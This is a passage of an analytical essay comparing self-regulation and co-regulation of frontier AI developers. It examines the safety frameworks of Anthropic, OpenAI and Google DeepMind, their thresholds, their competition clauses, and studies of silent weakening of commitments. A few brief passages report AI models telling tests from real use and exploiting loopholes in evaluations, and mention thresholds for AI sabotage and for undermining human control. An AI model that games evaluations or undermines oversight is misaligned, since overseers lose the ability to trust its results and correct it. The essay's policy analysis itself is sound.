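# Co-regulation and self-regulation of frontier AI developers: what each guarantees and what it leaves out

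## What is the difference between self-regulation and co-regulation?

Under self-regulation, companies in an industry write their own rules and hold themselves to them, without the backing of a public authority. Under co-regulation, law sets the goals and a public authority can enforce them, while the industry helps to write or apply the detailed rules. Both now apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a safety framework, which states how the developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. They can also sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve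 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, lists the severe risks that AI developers themselves name: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, advanced cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Thomas argues that such harms may be irreversible, so a court assessing them afterwards would come too late. Much therefore depends on what a company promises to do before it releases a model.

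### The definitions in EU law

The *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003), between the European Parliament, Council and Commission, defined self-regulation as the possibility for companies, employers and unions, non-governmental organisations or associations to adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". It defined co-regulation as a mechanism by which a law "entrusts the attainment of the objectives defined by the legislative authority" to recognised parties in the field, so legislators decide what the rules must achieve and leave it to them to work out how.

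The three institutions also laid down a procedure for co-regulation. The parties would draft a voluntary agreement, and the Commission would check that it complied with the law and forward it to Parliament and the Council. The underlying law could give them two months to suggest amendments or object to the agreement taking effect. Legislators also had to decide in advance what would happen if a party did not comply or the whole agreement failed. According to the European Parliament's summary *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003), a parliamentary committee wanted Parliament to reject any co-regulation law without explicit provisions for verification and for a "call-back mechanism", which would let legislators take back control of the matter.

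A new agreement replaced the 2003 one and has applied since 13 April 2016, according to EU Monitor's *Better Law-Making*. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), which deals with television and video-sharing services, still kept the 2003 definition of self-regulation almost word for word. It requires less of co-regulation, which "in its minimal form" provides a legal link between self-regulation and the national legislator. It adds that the state should be able to step in if the scheme misses its objectives, and that a legislative backstop, meaning a law to fall back on, had helped to make earlier codes work. Because the legal link can be quite weak, an arrangement may count as co-regulation and still leave the public authority with little to do.

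The EU definition of self-regulation is also narrower than everyday usage. It covers guidelines that several parties adopt "amongst themselves", which excludes a policy that a company writes for itself alone, such as a safety framework. It therefore helps to distinguish unilateral self-regulation, in which one company writes its rules, interprets them and can change them without anyone else's consent, from collective self-regulation, in which companies in an industry agree on rules together. The closest thing to a collective body for frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry organisation that coordinates risk management among its members. Thomas notes that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it, and that it has no statutory authority, mandatory membership or government oversight.

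This distinction matters because companies compete. A company that spends longer on testing than its rivals releases its models later and loses customers. If all of them agreed to the same testing period, none would be at a disadvantage. But competitors who coordinate can violate antitrust law, and any of them can leave a voluntary agreement when it becomes too expensive.

### Enforced self-regulation

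Company rules can also be combined with public enforcement. *Enforced Self-Regulation*, by the criminologist John Braithwaite (1982), proposes a way to do this, partly because governments cannot afford enough inspectors. In 1968 an American association of securities dealers inspected 45 percent of its members. The following year the government's regulator inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association.

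Company inspectors could also be more thorough than government inspectors. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one person for one day a year, on a date the staff knew in advance. At another firm, a quality manager slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether his staff would report them. Government inspectors had no legal authority to run such a test.

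So companies may be better at regulating themselves than the state is. But, Braithwaite wrote, "they are not necessarily more willing". Left alone, a company will stop violations that cost it money and others that cost it nothing. It will even stop a few that pay in the short run, for the sake of discipline among its staff. Advice that costs more than that it will commonly ignore. His remedy had five steps:

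1. The government compels each company to write rules that fit its own circumstances.
2. A regulatory agency ratifies the rules, or sends them back if they are too weak. Citizens' groups can comment, and the agency may not accept anything below minimum standards set by the legislature.
3. The company sets up an independent internal compliance group to monitor whether staff and managers follow the rules. Government inspectors mainly audit this group and make occasional spot checks.
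4. If managers overrule the group, the head of compliance must report it to the agency. Keeping quiet is a crime.
5. Breaking the ratified rules is an offence, and the agency can prosecute.

Braithwaite's main example was corporate accounting. Most countries required companies to present "true and fair" accounts, but prosecutors struggled to convict anyone because a defendant could always find an eminent accountant who disagreed about what that meant. If each company had to write specific accounting rules and get them ratified, a breach would be much easier to prove. Braithwaite also expected such rules to adapt quickly. When researchers discovered a new industrial hazard, every company would have to write stricter rules immediately, and companies willing to comply could follow their new rules while the agency was still arguing with the rest.

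This design depends heavily on ratification. Without it, a company could write rules so loose that it could hardly break them, and the threat of prosecution would be empty. But ratification can become routine. In American coal mining, about 90 percent of the dust-control plans that companies submitted were filled-in questionnaires from the agency. Braithwaite mentioned this to show that approval need not be expensive, but it also shows how little an approval can involve.

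He acknowledged other weaknesses. Company lawyers would study the rules more closely than any official and get the agency to approve provisions whose implications it had missed. He had no satisfactory answer to this, except that businesses find ways around every system. Nor could anyone fully guarantee the compliance group's independence, since managers can cut its budget, refuse its travel requests or give its staff the worst offices. He responded by citing drug companies in which tough compliance groups often won disputes with executives. But in that industry a defective product brings legal trouble and unhappy customers, so the company has its own reasons to listen. The evidence is a weaker guide to risks that fall mostly on people who never bought the product. He also thought some limits should not be negotiated with individual firms. He argued, for example, that the maximum level of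 coal dust in mines should be set nationally and that any mine unable to meet it should close.

### Why persuasion needs sanctions behind it

Ten years later, Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres asked more broadly how a regulator can get companies to cooperate. In *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), they observed that managers have mixed motives. They want profits, but many also want to obey the law and think of themselves as responsible people. Calculating companies will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. But a regulator that only punishes spends its money on litigation and offends the people who had meant to comply, who then look for loopholes. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore advised regulators to begin with cooperation, retaliate when a company cheats, and forgive it when it returns to compliance.

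They drew this as an enforcement pyramid. At the base, where most of the work happens, an inspector tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. This pyramid applies to single firms, and they drew a second one for whole industries. Its base is self-regulation, followed by enforced self-regulation, then direct government rules with discretionary punishment, and finally direct government rules with automatic punishment.

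The base of the enforcement pyramid depends on the top because a company that receives a polite request can comply now or stall. If nothing ever follows the request, the company loses nothing by stalling. Even where a fine may follow, negotiating can save money because it postpones the expense of complying and may reduce it. Prompt compliance becomes cheaper once the penalties grow with the delay. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that if governments "lop the tops off the enforcement pyramids", the prospects for self-regulation and persuasion get worse too.

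An agency also needs the sanctions in the middle of the pyramid. If its only sanction is to close a company down, it cannot credibly threaten to do so over a modest breach, because the company knows that the public and politicians would not accept it. Ayres and Braithwaite compared such an agency to a country with nuclear weapons and no conventional forces.

The evidence offered for the theory included a survey of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, in which one cluster of agencies held enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The central bank, for example, could take over other banks but mostly relied on quiet persuasion. This fits the theory, but the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others did. A regulator might also leave its powers unused because of capture, the process by which a regulated industry comes to steer its regulator or its rules to its own advantage.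 From the outside, a captured regulator can look the same as one that rarely needs to use its powers.

### What counts as accountability

For any of this to work, someone outside the company has to be able to demand answers. Under the definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an actor is accountable to a forum if it must explain and defend what it did, the forum can question it and judge its conduct, and it may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The consequences can be a fine or a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave it to parliament to act. The actor may never suffer any consequences, but Bovens insisted that they be possible because he thought an actor who could not face them was merely providing information.

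Accountability means answering for a decision after it has been made. A developer that publishes a long report on its safety tests but declines to answer questions about it is therefore transparent but not accountable. Consultation is not accountability either, because it takes place before the decision.

Bovens was writing about public bodies in the EU, so his definition needs some care when applied to companies. He allowed that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, as with a voluntary audit. A developer that hires an outside auditor and promises to answer its questions could therefore count as accountable, even though it could also decline to renew the auditor's contract.

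### Six questions for any instrument

The labels "self-regulation" and "co-regulation" do not settle much by themselves. Six questions, drawn from the work above, say more about what an instrument is worth:

1. Who writes it? The company knows its own models best, and it also knows which rules would hurt.
2. Who must approve it? An outsider with the power to send a draft back can stop a company from promising only what it was going to do anyway.
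3. Who can change it, and how will others know? A strict rule gives little protection if its author can relax it the day before it applies.
4. Who checks compliance, and with what access? Nobody can judge tests without seeing the results, and sometimes the model itself.
5. What follows a breach? The answer should include something between a stern letter and the closure of the company.
6. What happens to a company that refuses or leaves? If the answer is "nothing", the rules bind only those who are content to follow them.

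Under self-regulation, a developer might promise in its own published policy, "We will test each model before release." The same promise could appear under co-regulation in a code backed by law. For example, the law might require developers to control severe risks, while companies and outside experts draft the code and a public authority approves it and enforces it against the companies that sign.

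| Question | In the company's own policy | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The company | Companies and outside experts |
| Who must approve it? | Nobody outside the company | The public authority |
| Who can change it, and how will others know? | The company, which may or may not announce the change | The drafters, with the authority's approval and public notice |
| Who checks compliance, and with what access? | Company staff, or an auditor whose access the company decides | The authority, which can demand the test results and the model |
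| What follows a breach? | Criticism, and perhaps lost customers or staff | Questions, an order to run the missing tests, then fines |
| What happens to a company that refuses or leaves? | Nothing, since it made the promise alone | It must satisfy the authority in some other way that it meets the law |

Suppose the developer's usual tests take six weeks, but it releases a model after two days of them because a rival is about to release a competing one. Under its own policy, the developer decides whether two days count as testing. If that seems hard to defend, it can amend the policy first. It may answer journalists' questions, but it has no duty to unless a general law applies, such as a ban on misleading customers. Under the code, the authority can ask what the developer tested and why it stopped, and the developer has to answer.

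Legal force does not fix bad wording, however. The authority would still have to show that two days of tests were not "testing", and it would face the same difficulty that prosecutors had with "true and fair" accounts. It would also need staff who can understand the results. An authority with full legal powers but nobody who understands the models would do worse on the fourth question than a company that gave a competent auditor full access. The code is stronger in this example because the example gives it good answers, and a real code could have poor ones.

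Self-regulation and co-regulation are two ends of a range, and real instruments fall along it. Ayres and Braithwaite assumed that state regulation and self-regulation always mix, and thought the useful task was choosing the mixture. When companies make a pledge to a government, they have a powerful audience, but if no law backs the pledge, breaking it may lead only to embarrassment. A law can punish a developer for breaking its own safety framework and still let the developer write that framework without anyone's approval. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to co-regulation, although signing it is voluntary.

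## What does a developer promise in its own safety framework?

Most safety frameworks consist of conditional promises. The developer names a harm, describes the capabilities a model would need to contribute to it, promises to test for them, and says what it will do if the tests find them. Other clauses cover who decides on release and how the company can change the framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve published frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

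The companies with the strongest models revise their safety frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was working on a new version.

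### Risk domains and thresholds

Each company chooses which dangers its framework covers. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk passes five tests: the capability could plausibly lead to harm, the company can measure the capability, the harm would be severe, existing tools could not already cause it, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

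The three companies have made different choices:

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make weapons that could cause catastrophic damage; a higher threshold covers novel weapons | The model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats; a higher threshold covers novel ones | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
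| Cyberattacks | No threshold | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws; a higher threshold covers many hardened critical systems | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Automated AI research | The model could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | The model is worth a capable mid-career assistant for every researcher; a higher threshold covers full automation | Use of the model substantially accelerates AI progress; a higher threshold covers full automation of any research team |
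| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | The model can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) |
| AI acting against human control | Widely trusted systems could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences | No threshold of its own, but further research | The company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control |

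A company may still address a danger where the table shows a gap. OpenAI deals with persuasion through other policies, and Anthropic can discuss cyberattacks in its risk reports. But no level of hacking ability triggers anything under Anthropic's thresholds, and the company didn't need anyone outside it to agree to that omission.

A threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Words like "meaningful" and "significantly" leave plenty of room for argument, and numbers only partly solve the problem. Anthropic's test for automated research is whether the pace of progress has doubled. In its example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, they make two years' gains in one, and because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. To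 apply the test, Anthropic must also estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help and judge whether AI plausibly caused the difference. In July 2026 it added that the threshold is not met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown from other causes, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Evaluations

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release and can follow them with more demanding ones, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. It still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, meant to signal that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It fully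 assesses a new model before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases. It repeats the full assessment for later versions only if it thinks new capabilities could undermine its earlier conclusion.

Anthropic relies less on tests fixed in advance. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that sets out the evidence on its models, the remaining risks and the reasons for accepting them. It does not have to publish a new report for each release, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

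None of the three companies relies on test scores alone to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's decision also "reflects holistic judgment". Using judgment is reasonable because a reassuring score may mean little. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. But this discretion also allows staff to explain away an alarming result.

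Outside experts could reduce that danger, but the companies mostly decide when to call on them. OpenAI promises to work with independent testers "when available and feasible" if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can also ask for a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers see almost everything and may publish their disagreements. This arrangement is fairly strong, but Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold that makes a review compulsory.

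### Required safeguards

OpenAI's framework uses the firmest language. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before release, and a model that reaches Critical must have them during development as well.

Google DeepMind assesses whether safeguards have reduced the risk to "an acceptable level". For misuse by outsiders, it requires this only for external releases, so it can keep developing the model and using it internally. It also recommends a level of security against theft for each threshold, but can depart from it if it judges that "the level of security applied is adequate". The specific measures "may be determined" when a model reaches the threshold, so readers cannot know them in advance.

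Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The current policy promises less, and separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are similar for models that help with known biological weapons. Anthropic will keep or improve its present protections, including filters that block dangerous exchanges and rewards for people who find ways round them. The two differ more for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and examine its models for dangerous behaviour.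 Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level" of such advanced AI.

### When a rival is less careful

Anthropic says it made the change because of competition. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the world might end up less safe. All three companies have written this concern into their rules.

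OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind attaches fewer conditions. When it weighs the risk of misuse, it may consider what other public models can do. If they are as capable and have few safeguards, it says "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It does not promise to announce that it has relied on this argument, or to keep stronger safeguards than the rival.

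Anthropic promises to delay a model that passes its automated-research threshold in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk, in which case it will at least match their precautions. The promise does not cover a careless competitor close behind, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. There, it would only "strongly consider" a pause. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others are adding to the risk anyway, it must explain the comparison in its Risk Report, and the board and the Trust must approve the report.

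These clauses address a real problem, since a safeguard that drives users to a more dangerous product may achieve little. But if every developer measures itself against the others, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's version limits this decline best, because it requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and to tell people what it has done.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

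At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". That person can also decide without the group, so the group cannot hold up a decision. The board can reverse these decisions.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgement about risk and release. They normally tell the board and the Trust afterwards. Google DeepMind leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. Its governance section is one paragraph long, and the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin.

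The same people largely control the rules. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes recommendations on proposed amendments and leadership decides. The amendment clause contains no promise to tell the public in advance. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and sends changes to its own "corporate governance bodies". Anthropic is stricter. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text with a record of the changes, but it may do so on the day they take effect.

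### Working through one clause

OpenAI's strictest promise is to "halt further development" when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

If the company concludes that a half-trained model has reached this level and it has not yet written the standard, it cannot continue training the model. Critical safeguards apply whether or not the company plans to release the model. This is a serious constraint for a company that has already paid for much of a training run.

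OpenAI could still do a good deal without breaking the promise:

- It could keep training while its staff investigate whether the model is really Critical. A model that it merely forecasts to reach the level needs extra safeguards, but the order to halt is attached to the threshold itself.
- It could write the missing standard in a week and resume once it judged that its safeguards were sufficient. No outsider has to approve either step.
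- It could train a different model. The clause does not make clear whether "further development" includes successors.
- It could amend the clause.

OpenAI soon had to apply this clause. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and security for OpenAI's research. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. On a narrow reading, the order to halt did not apply during the 25 days between the first and last of these documents, because "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached". On a more cautious reading, it applied from 7 August. The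 framework gives no rule for choosing between these readings.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve frameworks for this kind of weakness. The researchers, from the research organisation SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs the process. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers gave their reasoning and suggested improvements.

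Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies scored near zero on finding risks that nobody had listed in advance. All scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, which they tended to describe with words like "severe" or "acceptable". Their measures against loss of control over AI systems were mostly research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

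Stelling and colleagues assessed whether written commitments existed, so an 18 percent score does not measure how safe a company is. They acknowledged that the documents might not reflect what companies do. A careful company with a vague document would score badly. The benchmark came from earlier work by one member of the team, and another team might have weighted it differently. The study first appeared in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and Google DeepMind updated its framework, so the scores may not match the current texts.

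The comparison between companies is harder to dismiss, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, while promising only what at least one company had already promised. The gap was largest in governance, where the best practices together would score 75 percent and the median company scored 20. Any company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor now, whereas learning how to contain a deceptive model may take years of research.

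### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee any mitigation?

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) use affordance analysis, a method that separates what a text demands from what it merely encourages or allows. They argue that the framework guarantees no mitigation because it lets OpenAI's chief executive release even very dangerous systems.

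Some of the wording commits developers to specific measures. OpenAI writes that models at the High level "must have" sufficient safeguards before release, and that it "will require" a list of security practices for them, including multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. An employee could check whether these practices are in place.

Other passages support them. The duty begins only when OpenAI classifies a model as High. The safeguards against misuse are examples, not "a definitive checklist". The advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but leadership can reject its advice. One reasonable reading, perhaps the one OpenAI intended, is that the chief executive may accept only the risk that remains after the mandatory safeguards are in place. But the chief executive also decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, so this limit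 works only if the chief executive respects it or the board steps in.

So the paper's title overstates what the framework's text shows, because OpenAI does promise mitigation. But the chief executive decides whether the company has kept that promise, so anyone outside OpenAI who wants to rely on it is in nearly the position that Coggins and colleagues describe.

### The case for rules that companies write alone

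These frameworks still have much in their favour, partly because they came early. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, before the EU had a Code of Practice. A developer that waited for legislation would have had no public rules for severe risks then.

The companies also learned things that a regulator could hardly have known. Anthropic (2026) reports on its page of policy updates that it reviewed its compliance after a year and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It also found that testing every three months pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well, and that it had promised a safety margin its methods could not reliably measure. A legislature that had put those rules into a statute in 2023 would have needed to amend it a year later. Frontier AI supports Braithwaite's expectation that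 company-written rules would adapt quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

A company can weaken its own rules as quickly as it can strengthen them. Anthropic responded to its late tests by doubling the permitted interval between tests to six months. Its reason was sensible, and the tests may have improved, but a company looking for an excuse could have given the same reason. Outsiders had no say in the change.

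A framework can also change what happens inside a company. Anthropic calls its public goals a "forcing function" for safety work, which needs several teams to cooperate and can conflict with commercial priorities. A safety researcher who wants more time or computing power can cite a published promise, which is a better argument than a personal opinion. Stelling and colleagues add that one company's specific commitment makes it harder for others to call that commitment impractical.

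Company frameworks have also helped legislators, who find it easier to require what several companies already do than to invent new requirements. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The danger is that legislators also copy the frameworks' vague parts into law.

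Companies can also promise more than the law requires. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework included "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). Those extra promises may be valuable, but they are also the ones most likely to be backed only by the company's word.

### What a framework guarantees without a law

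If no law enforces a framework, outsiders can still read it, compare it with the company's behaviour, and complain when the two differ. Anthropic also promises to show full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, investigate anonymous complaints, and refrain from contracts that stop people raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, it will pay an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe.

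Bovens's definition of accountability can include voluntary audits like this one. Anthropic could lose customers, staff or its reputation over a bad review, but the review would not require it to withdraw a model. Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would probably work best under "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties".

A framework without legal backing therefore guarantees very little about how safe the next model will be. Anthropic has the strictest amendment procedure of the three, but it could still weaken its policy and release a model under the new version the same day without breaking that procedure, as long as the board had approved the change after consulting the Trust.

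## Do developers keep the promises they wrote themselves?

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. Suppose a company promises to test its models every three months and then waits five, which breaks the promise. If it had changed "three months" to "six months" beforehand, it would have kept its promise while running the same test on the same day.

There is far more evidence about whether developers rewrite their promises than about whether they break them. Outsiders can spot a rewrite by comparing two public documents, but they usually need to know what happened inside the company to spot a breach.

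### How much changes without an announcement

The most detailed evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven developers had issued at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment, producing 710 entries.

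Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Changing "will" to "may" counts, but rewording at the same strength does not. Zhu then classified each material change by what someone could learn from the company's own explanation alone. A change was announced if the explanation showed that this commitment had changed and in which direction, partly announced if it named the type of commitment but not what happened to it, and silent otherwise.

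The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company did not identify. The strict form counts partly announced changes as silent and the lenient form does not. When OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework with version 2, for example, it made 42 material changes. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and left 10 silent:

- Strict rate: (10 + 14) / 42 = 57 percent
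- Lenient rate: 10 / 42 = 24 percent

Across the eight revisions that companies explained at all, the strict rate was 64 percent (252 of 392 changes) and the lenient rate was 30 percent (118 changes). xAI explained none of its four revisions, so it has no rate.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened or removed them |
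|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

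Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also tightened the commitment in another respect, but without these mixed cases the share is still 70 percent. Neither figure includes the 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every new commitment made its framework stricter, the 230 changes that loosened commitments would make up just under half of all material changes.

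Companies were also less open about weakenings. On the strict count, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Companies left out both kinds of change entirely about equally often, but when they weakened a commitment, they were more likely to mention the subject without saying whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. For instance, in 2025 Google DeepMind illustrated its threshold for automated AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It later dropped the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

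In the beta version, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Version 2 has only a discretionary clause on outside testing, and OpenAI left this change, like others, out of its twelve-item changelog. By contrast, when Anthropic strengthened its policy in April 2026, it described the change on its policy page and published a redline (a copy with every edit marked). The change gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

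Redlines show every change. Zhu examined Anthropic's redline for the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes. Readers who had only the company's two written summaries would have missed two of those changes. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter and whether they strengthen or weaken the commitments, but anyone can check it.

Anthropic was the only company to publish redlines, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. It explained that revision in more than 14,000 words but, by the strict count, did not mention 58 of the 86 changes. One unmentioned change was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

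California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog. Neither requires a list of every change. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67 percent for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but there is no sign yet that it has helped. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

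### How far to trust the numbers

One person designed the study's rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out all the reliability checks, and no second human coded anything independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

The coders agreed closely on whether a commitment had changed, but less on whether the company had announced the change. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two further Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's answers, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is particularly fragile, as it fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate only moved from 67 to 64 percent.

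The results also depend on how finely one divides a document. If announcing any change in a section counts as announcing all of them, the strict rate falls to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. Even by the lenient measure, then, companies gave no hint of any change in one in five of the sections they materially altered.

Zhu doesn't claim that companies hide changes on purpose. The people who write a changelog may summarise a revision's main themes and overlook changes to individual promises. That would explain the gaps in changelogs, but not why companies were vaguer about the promises they weakened. Zhu thinks this vagueness fits organisations that advertise what they add and draw less attention to what they loosen, though the writers may just be more enthusiastic about the new parts.

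### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise that a developer later rewrote is Anthropic's commitment to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, to pause scaling or delay release whenever its ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". According to GovAI, the only exception for competition was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

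Anthropic loosened this commitment in October 2024. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", for example with temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's explanation of the revision. The company also widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, provided Anthropic also pressed the US government to act.

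Version 2.2, from May 2025, still required Anthropic to pause training if a partly trained model became too capable for the company's security measures. But it also narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic put that standard into effect for the first time that month.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause, mainly because of competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave three further reasons:

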